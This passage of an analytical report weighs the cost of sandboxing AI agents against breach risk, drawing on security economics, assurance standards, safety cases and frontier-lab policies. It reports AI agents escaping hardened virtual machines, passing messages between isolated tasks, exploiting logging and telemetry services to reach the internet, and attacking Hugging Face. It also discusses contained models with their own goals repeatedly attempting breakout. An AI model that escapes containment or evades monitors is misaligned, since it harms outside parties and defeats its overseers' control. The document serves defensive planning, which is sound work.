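An operator choosing a sandbox should therefore compare the available steps one at a time, without applying a 37% limit. The model still helps operators avoid the opposite mistake of treating the whole expected loss as a security budget, even when most of the money would prevent very little harm.

### Attackers who respond

Gordon and Loeb hold the probability of an attack fixed, however much the company spends. Ebel and Mitra add an attacker who sees how strong the system is and decides how many attempts to make. The attacker weighs the chance of gaining G, which grows with each attempt, against a cost of c per attempt, and gives up entirely when s, the probability that an attempt succeeds, falls to

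1 − exp(−c/G).

Suppose each attempt to breach a system costs an attacker $1,000 and a breach is worth $10,000 to them. If each attempt succeeds 75% of the time, the attacker does best by making about two attempts, and the overall chance of a breach is 93%. If the system is improved until each attempt succeeds only 24% of the time, the attacker does best by making nearly four attempts, so the chance of a breach falls only to 63%. At a success rate of about 9.5%, an attempt costs more than its expected return, so the attacker has no financial reason to try.

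Lowering p can therefore raise the number of attempts at first, and much of the benefit comes when the attacker is about to give up. Ebel and Mitra find that the defender's best investment is generally well above the Gordon-Loeb figure. The best investment can also jump when the system's initial vulnerability changes slightly.

Their model suits an outsider who hijacks an agent for money. A contained AI system with its own goals is harder to deter because the operator pays for its attempts, so c is close to zero and the system would keep trying even if success was very unlikely. The operator can change this by ending the run at the first refused attempt that looks deliberate, but this would also stop some useful work when a simple error is mistaken for a deliberate attempt.

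Attempts may also come in bursts. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) replaces the original one-period model with one that allows for such bursts. 100 attempts in one week are worse than 100 spread over a year for an operator who is slow to notice breaches, because the operator has less time to repair the boundary after the first success.

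### When nobody knows the probabilities

Biologists have tried this kind of calculation for laboratories that make viruses more dangerous to study them. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, reports that Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance of causing a pandemic at 0.01 to 0.1% per laboratory per year. Fouchier, who did such research, started from the same data but allowed for his laboratory's special precautions, and estimated one pandemic in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 3 million, even though biologists have decades of accident records, which operators of AI sandboxes lack.

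Very small figures like Fouchier's run into the same limit as a proof whose assumptions may be false. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express it as a formula. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument behind the calculation is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, the real risk is about one in a million. A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is a fairly generous assumption. By one estimate, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. A second, independent argument helps, because both would have to be wrong.

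An operator can often decide without knowing q exactly. Suppose a breach does $1 million of harm and the operator knows only that the agent will make between 10 and 1,000 attempts a year. The verified boundary is cheaper than the virtual machine above 333 attempts. If the whole range were on one side of 333, the uncertainty wouldn't matter. Because the range includes values on both sides, the operator can compare the cost of each mistake. The virtual machine could cost up to $18 million more than the better option, and the verified boundary up to $8.7 million more, so a cautious operator would choose the verified boundary.

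Real ranges can also be wide. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* starts from an estimated annual probability of 0.002 to 0.1% that accidents in such research in the United States cause a pandemic. It doubles this to include deliberate misuse and multiplies it by four to cover other countries, which gives 0.016 to 0.8%. The top of the range is 50 times the bottom, but even the bottom may justify precautions when the harm is millions of deaths.

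Another approach is to use the highest value of q that the evidence allows, though with little evidence this can be far too high. AISI's 122 runs without a breakout attempt allow a q of up to about 2.5%, which would mean up to 250,000 attempts a year for a laboratory with 10 million runs a year. By the rule of three, showing that there would be no more than 100 attempts a year would take 300,000 test runs without an attempt.

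Multiplying the averages of q and p also gives the wrong answer if the two rise together, as they may when a new model both tries to break out more often and succeeds more often. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model makes 10 attempts a year and succeeds in 1% of them, and a 10% chance that it makes 910 attempts and succeeds in 21%. The averages are 100 attempts and a 3% success rate, as for the virtual machine in the example, and their product is 3 breaches a year. The expected number is actually about 19, nearly all from the second case. The operator should work out the harm in each case before averaging.

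### Harm to other people

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, much of the harm fell on a company that had no part in the test. An operator that counts only its own losses will choose too weak a boundary. Suppose each breach does $10 million of harm and the operator bears $1 million of it. The virtual machine then costs the operator $4 million a year, and the verified boundary costs it $10.3 million. Choosing the virtual machine saves the operator $6.3 million a year, but outsiders lose an extra $24.3 million.

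The US Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), warned that such effects can make it rational for companies to spend less on security than society needs. Making the operator pay for all the harm would correct the incentive in this example, but it wouldn't work for a disaster that cost more than the operator could pay.

### Harm without a clear limit

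The formula works less well for very large harms. If H is infinite, N × q × p × H is infinite for any p above zero, so every boundary looks equally bad. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses for a related reason. They assume a company cares only about its average result, which is unrealistic when one loss could destroy it. A company that wants to avoid that risk should spend more than the amount their model gives.

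*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people should act. Critics object that someone could then demand anything by describing a big enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. The paper replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This answers the objection for AI development as a whole but is less convincing for a single run of one agent, where the probability may well be tiny. An operator therefore still needs a finite value for H.

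Economists put finite values on deaths. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses a value of $10 million per life, which implies that people would each pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of dying. He calculates that if AI poses a 1% risk of death over the next two decades, spending 5% of national income a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1% is justified even if future generations are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on catastrophic risks.

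At $10 million per life, a breach that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm. In the example, the verified boundary with the audit leads to 0.03 breaches a year, so the expected harm would be $300 billion a year. Reducing that to $1 million would require a breach rate of one in 10 million per year. The operator couldn't test for a rate that low or trust a calculation that produced it.

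### Limiting what a breach can do

Lowering H may be cheaper than lowering q or p. For the agent whose breach would do $100 million of harm, the best arrangement costs $15 million a year. If the operator can limit the agent's access so that a breach does at most $1 million of harm, using the virtual machine alone brings the total cost down to $4 million a year. The limit is worthwhile if it reduces the agent's usefulness by less than $11 million a year.

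In Anthropic's example of such a limit, operators can deploy a read-only database agent far more widely than one that can change live data. A cap also helps when q and p are uncertain, because it still works if both estimates are badly wrong.

Any cap on the harm an agent can do has to hold even after the agent escapes the sandbox. If the password for the live database is on the same computer as the sandbox, an agent that takes over the computer may find it. It is safer to keep the password on a different machine or use a read-only database account. An operator can't easily cap the harm from an agent with an open internet connection, because the agent could attack almost anyone.

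### When not to run the system

The formula identifies the cheapest way to run a system, but the operator may do better by not running it. If the agent is worth $12 million a year and the cheapest arrangement costs $15 million, the agent isn't worth running within any available boundary.

People have also made this argument about dangerous experiments outside AI. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) apply the Nuremberg Code, a statement of medical research ethics that permits an experiment that endangers human life only if its benefits outweigh the risks and cannot be obtained more safely. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. If those fears were justified, people could avoid the risk by not running the collider.

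In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the model's blast radius too high. It expects that releasing similarly capable models will become appropriate as defenders strengthen important systems and safeguards improve. A decision not to release a model can therefore be temporary, and waiting may also make verification cheaper.

Anthropic also argues that the downside of not deploying agents grows as they learn to do the work of whole teams. This downside belongs in the calculation. But a developer gains directly from a release while outsiders bear part of the harm, so its own estimate is likely to favour release.

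The second condition in the Nuremberg Code also affects the calculation, because the operator has to compare the new system with the safest alternative as well as with doing nothing. Suppose a new model would bring in $20 million a year and cost $15 million to contain, including the expected harm, which leaves $5 million. If an older, less capable model brings in $9 million and costs $1 million to contain, it leaves $8 million, so the operator is $3 million better off with the older one.

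## Graded levels of assurance in practice

Operators rarely have the numbers for a comparison like that. Institutions that buy or license dangerous technology usually sort systems into levels instead, based on the harm a failure could do, and set checks for each level. A buyer can then ask for a level without repeating the checks. But a higher level can mean either that the system fails less often or only that its developer did more work on it.

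### The Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, an international standard since 1999, replaced separate American, Canadian and European schemes for judging the security of computer products. The vendor states what the product protects and against whom, then pays an approved laboratory to check it. A national authority certifies the result, usually at one of seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs).

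| Level | Official name | What the laboratory gets to examine | Attacker to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | A description of the product's interfaces | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | An outline of the design and the vendor's tests | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | More of the design, and controls on the development site | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Source code | Enhanced-basic |
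| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | A design in a structured notation | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of the security policy | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | A mathematical specification of the design, with proofs | High |

To fill in the last column, the laboratory looks for attacks and scores each by the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. An attack scores 10 points if it takes a month (4 points) and an expert (6 points) but needs only public information, easy access and ordinary equipment. A basic attacker can carry out attacks of up to 9 points, so a product with this weakness could still pass at EAL3 but not at EAL4.

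The levels therefore partly track how much effort a break-in takes, which is what Littlewood and colleagues wanted to measure. But the score also depends on the attacker's tools. If an AI system lets a merely competent user find the same attack in a day, the score drops to 3 and the product should fail at every level, though its certificate stays the same until a laboratory re-evaluates it.

Published cost figures are sparse. In the mid to late 1990s, vendors reported spending $1 million and even $2.5 million on evaluations comparable to EAL4. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed the scheme in 2006 and gave costs from roughly $100,000 at EAL2 to several hundred thousand dollars at EAL4. A laboratory with 10 million sandboxed runs a year could easily afford one such evaluation. But a certificate covers only one version in one configuration, and few AI laboratories go long without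 changing their sandboxes.

An assurance level also means little without the vendor's statement of which attackers the product protects against. Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002 but still needed security patches afterwards. It had been evaluated on the assumption that users were not hostile and that attempts to breach security would be accidental or casual. A skilled AI system with its own goals fits neither assumption, so an operator who relied on the level alone would have a product evaluated against a different kind of attacker.

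Products at EAL7 tend to be very small. One is the Dutch company Fox-IT's data diode, which lets data through in only one direction. An operator could use a diode to send logs out of a sandbox to a monitor with no path back.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns in chemical plants, sets a target failure rate for each of its four safety integrity levels (SILs). The target is a probability of failure per demand, which corresponds to p, for systems that have to act no more than once a year, and a rate of dangerous failures per hour for systems that act more often. The last column applies the rule of three to the weaker end of the per-demand range.

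| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 30,000 |

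On the hourly scale, a better sandbox boundary can get a lower SIL, because the hourly target covers the whole system in use, including how often something tests the boundary. The laboratory's agents make 100,000 attempts a year, or about 11 an hour. If the laboratory's boundary fails once in 10 million attempts, it fails about 1.1 times per million hours, which is only SIL 1. The single developer's agents make 50 attempts a year. If the developer's boundary fails once in 100,000 attempts, it fails about 0.06 times per million hours, which is SIL 3.

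Engineers can use the failure records of parts that wear out to calculate whether a hardware design meets its target. They also have to allow for failures with a common cause, usually by assuming a fixed share, as was done earlier for two layers of containment. Software has no such records, so the standard instead lists development methods for each level. At SIL 4, for example, it highly recommends formal methods. The failure rate attached to a SIL 4 program is therefore a target, and the evidence for it is mostly the effort that went into development. Nobody has shown that following the listed methods produces software that fails less than once in 10,000 demands. This matters for sandboxes because they are nearly all software. The targets also assume that demands arise by accident, not from an adversary searching for one that causes a failure.

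### The VAX security kernel

Before the Common Criteria, the US Department of Defense graded systems from D to A1 under the Orange Book, its 1980s standard for trusted computers. A1 required a mathematical specification of the design, a proof that the security policy was consistent, and a formal search for covert channels. It did not require a proof that the code was correct, which the seL4 team later produced for its own system.

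In 1981, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) began work on a hypervisor for its VAX computers that was meant to reach level A1. One computer could run several virtual machines that held secrets at different classification levels, and the hypervisor controlled what passed between them. To slow timing channels, the engineers made the virtual machines' clocks slightly random, the same technique as adding noise to a shared processor.

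The kernel worked, and its engineers did much of their development in virtual machines running on it, according to *A Retrospective on the VAX VMM Security Kernel* (Karger, Zurko and colleagues, 1991). But DEC cancelled it in 1990, before it went on sale. Steve Lipner, who had managed the project, later wrote with two colleagues that weak demand and American export controls were among the reasons.

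Buyers split the cost of extra assurance, as they would the cost of a shared audit. If that cost were $30 million, each buyer would pay $3,000 if there were 10,000 of them, but $600,000 if there were only 50. Most companies in 1990 had no reason to run a stranger's hostile program next to their secrets, so DEC's potential buyers were governments and a few others, and export controls excluded some of those. Amazon could later pay for a proof of its Nitro engine because it spreads the cost over every customer of a cloud service, including those who didn't ask for a proof.

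High assurance can sell, but the VAX kernel shows that buyers may not pay for it, even when the engineering succeeds, if they bear only a small part of the harm or don't believe the attacker is real. AI laboratories now have more reason to believe that the attacker is real.

### RAND's levels for model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels according to the kind of attacker a laboratory should be able to stop.

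| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Days of work and up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | Weeks and up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, months and up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year and up to $10 million |
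| SL5 | Those agencies' top priorities | A thousand people, years and up to $1 billion |

These levels measure the attacker's effort in money, but "usually" does not specify a probability. The simplest version of Littlewood and colleagues' effort model assumes that every dollar spent has the same chance of success. Under that assumption, a laboratory that wants to stop 95% of million-dollar operations has to make the average break-in cost about $20 million. RAND's researchers based the safeguards for each level on expert judgement, not on counts of failed attacks, so a laboratory can adopt them all without knowing whether the average break-in would cost $20 million or $2 million.

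The levels also concern a particular harm, the theft of weights. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, points out that the levels don't grade whether a sandbox will contain an agent. Some of the protection also helps with containment, since a limit on outgoing data slows a model that copies itself as much as it slows a thief. But an agent can attack another company over an open connection without taking any weights.

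### Scoring a sandbox layer by layer

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* (georgebuilds, March 2026) divides an agent sandbox into seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of destructive actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4. At 0 there is no enforcement, and at 1 a process can ignore the restriction. At 2 software enforces it, and at 3 the kernel enforces it in a way the process can't undo. At 4 the thing to be protected is not inside the sandbox. A second score, from 0 to 3, records how finely the operator can set the rules.

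georgebuilds had scored 26 products by the first version, which is still awaiting community review. The strength scores for two suggested combinations are as follows. A dash means that the product has no such layer.

| Layer | E2B | E2B with Warden | Claude Code | Claude Code with nono |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Resource limits | 4 | 4 | – | – |
| Files | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
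| Network | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Credentials | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Destructive actions | – | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Logging | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The table shows a common mistake, which is to combine strong isolation with passwords the agent can read. E2B's microVM gets the top score for isolation, but the product passes passwords to the agent as ordinary settings. georgebuilds says a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable passwords gives a false sense of security, and events in 2026 support this.

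The scores are much weaker evidence of reliability, because they describe the kind of mechanism and not how often it fails. A microVM is scored 4 because the host's resources are supposedly absent from it, yet Andronchik and Lokhmakov could reach more risky kernel features from E2B than from gVisor. According to TechRadar, nearly all the scores also come from reading documentation. The project supplies a program that directly tests the claims made about a sandbox. Wider use of it would improve the evidence, though it can only confirm that known routes are closed.

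The rule for combining products is also doubtful. georgebuilds takes the higher score at each layer, which is right only if the stronger control governs every access. If someone adds Warden to E2B but leaves the old passwords where the agent can read them, the credentials layer should still score 1. Singh and colleagues warn that joining two test environments can also create a new path for data or commands between them.

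According to TechRadar, the taxonomy counts data theft as addressed if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. E2B and Claude Code both fail only on credentials, and both combinations pass. But TechRadar also gives a 2 to the network boundary that failed in the Hugging Face attack, so a boundary of that kind meets the pass mark. It also points out that no layer covers what happens after a failure, and that the logging score doesn't measure how quickly an alarm reaches a person.

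### The weakest piece of evidence

The weakest-link rule that Singh and colleagues propose combines scores in the opposite way, by taking the lowest. They grade evidence as absent, weak, moderate or strong on fifteen dimensions, of which containment is one. For a claim D, the operator lists the dimensions whose failure would by itself defeat the claim, Rel(D). If e(d) is the grade on dimension d, the claim can be graded no higher than

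L(D) = min e(d), over all d in Rel(D).

Under the grading rule, containment counts as strong only if somebody has tested both the boundary and the means of stopping the system. It counts as moderate if it is well documented but not fully tested, and as absent if there is too little public evidence to judge.

One of their examples is an agent that completes tasks on an imitation website. Its developer has strong records of what the agent did and can repeat the runs. But the grade is absent for the claim that the agent is safe to use with real accounts, because nobody has tested containment with them. More runs on the imitation site would not raise that grade. The developer can either get the missing evidence or claim only that the agent completes tasks with the access it had in the test.

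An operator can use this to decide what to spend money on next. In the shop's case, the engineer would examine the list of approved websites before paying for another review of the hypervisor. It also prevents the common sales claim that a whole system is trustworthy because one part has been formally verified.

The result is still only a cap. Singh and colleagues say that the rule gives neither a probability of safety nor a lower bound on reliability, and that strong grades throughout don't prove that the parts are enough together. If a claim depends on five independent facts, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is about 77%, well below the 95% for the weakest fact. Choosing what goes into Rel(D) also takes judgement, and a company that wants a good grade has a reason to leave something out. Singh and colleagues forbid dropping a dimension because its grade is inconvenient,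 but an outsider has to enforce that.

### Safety cases

A safety case sets out that choice so that others can challenge it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as nuclear power have used safety cases for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

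An assurance case for a sandboxed training run might claim that no agent in it can contact the internet. It would support this with smaller claims: that the network has no open route, that the services the agents use can't relay messages, and that the run uses the same settings the testers attacked. Each would need its own evidence, and a reader could challenge any of them. The format has no built-in levels. An operator can ask for a longer case where the danger is greater, but length reflects the effort put into a case, not how much assurance it provides.

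A safety case doesn't protect against bad reasoning. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who compiled the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had missed the dangers that probably caused the fire. An AI company that writes a safety case to justify a run it has already scheduled risks making the same mistake.

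OpenAI adopted the idea after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI safety cases can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

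To test containment, the guidelines recommend using partly trained versions of the model to repeatedly attack the sandbox, its host machines, the outer network and every service the model could reach. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

On 23 October, OpenAI reported that in such attacks its agents had escaped from hardened virtual machines and passed messages between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. According to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents did not find a way onto the internet that was both easy to use and hidden from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI now includes this kind of testing, with large amounts of computing, in the safety cases used to decide whether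 a run may proceed.

The statement about the internet allows that some routes may have been difficult and others easy but visible. It therefore depends on the monitors as well as the barriers, and under the weakest-link rule it can be no stronger than the evidence for the monitors. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had kept some connections for measurements, logging and logins. The agents found flaws in almost all of those services, and the flaws gave them limited internet access.

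OpenAI wrote in August that it had designed its network controls so that one compromised service would not by itself give access to the internet. The October findings suggest that it had not yet achieved this everywhere. Strong models also got through the core boundary when told to attack it, which makes it less reassuring that only settings and connecting services failed in the year's incidents. OpenAI says it has since strengthened the defences and sent fixes to the makers of the software.

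This kind of testing is closer to a measurement than anything in the older schemes, because the testers resemble the system to be contained. To estimate p from it, an outsider would need to know how many serious attempts the agents made and how many succeeded after the repairs, but "large amounts of computing" describes only the effort spent.

### What companies and the law require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of model capability. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs safeguards before release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm. Such a model also needs safeguards during development, so containment during training is compulsory only at this level. At either level, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the Safety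 Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, advises on whether they do. Management can overrule the group, subject to oversight by a board committee.

Practice has become stricter than those two levels suggest. In August, OpenAI began requiring its strictest isolation for all work with Astra, which it thought might be Critical, and for all hacking-related work with any model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before each step from research to internal use to release. During research, the model runs in a sandbox inside a virtual machine, and a network perimeter cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. As a model moves towards release and gets more access, OpenAI relies less on this isolation and more on the model's own behaviour.

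The same post says that the Hugging Face attack showed why nobody should rely on sandboxing alone. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This addition addresses a gap that TechRadar found in the taxonomy. Under the August rules, an alert could take 30 minutes to go out, and staff had another 30 to rule out a false alarm. If those limits still apply, nearly all the delay comes before the order to stop.

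Anthropic modelled its levels on those of biological laboratories, where staff handle more dangerous germs behind stronger barriers. In May 2025, it applied the third level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The security rules at that level were mainly meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the weights. One rule capped the rate at which data could leave the machines that held the weights, as Lampson had long ago proposed for a channel that can't be closed. Staff can check such a cap by measuring traffic. Most other requirements at that level were lists of safeguards, with no specified failure rate.

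The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has no numbered security levels. Companies that sign it commit to naming the attackers their security should withstand, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The code treats a model that copies itself out as a kind of insider, and it lists sandboxes around models among its measures. Companies define their own grades of risk and explain in a report to the EU's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. This resembles a safety case written for a regulator, and its value depends on how well the regulator can find gaps in the argument.

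In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which matches the company's practices to the code and to California's law on frontier AI (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers released models and, "in some cases", internal models that might evade oversight. It is unclear from the wording how far this coverage extends to a training run, where the summer's trouble began.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the outside organizations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will also work with OpenAI's internal models and systems, partly to meet OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will study whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether the safeguards would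 detect it. These studies bear on q and on the chance of detecting a breach, but as ITPro describes them, none of the four assignments is to attack the sandbox.

A common standard may follow. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If it adopts containment levels, it could avoid the older schemes' main weakness by requiring companies to report, for each version of a boundary, how many skilled attempts it faced, how strong the attacking model was, and how many attempts got through.
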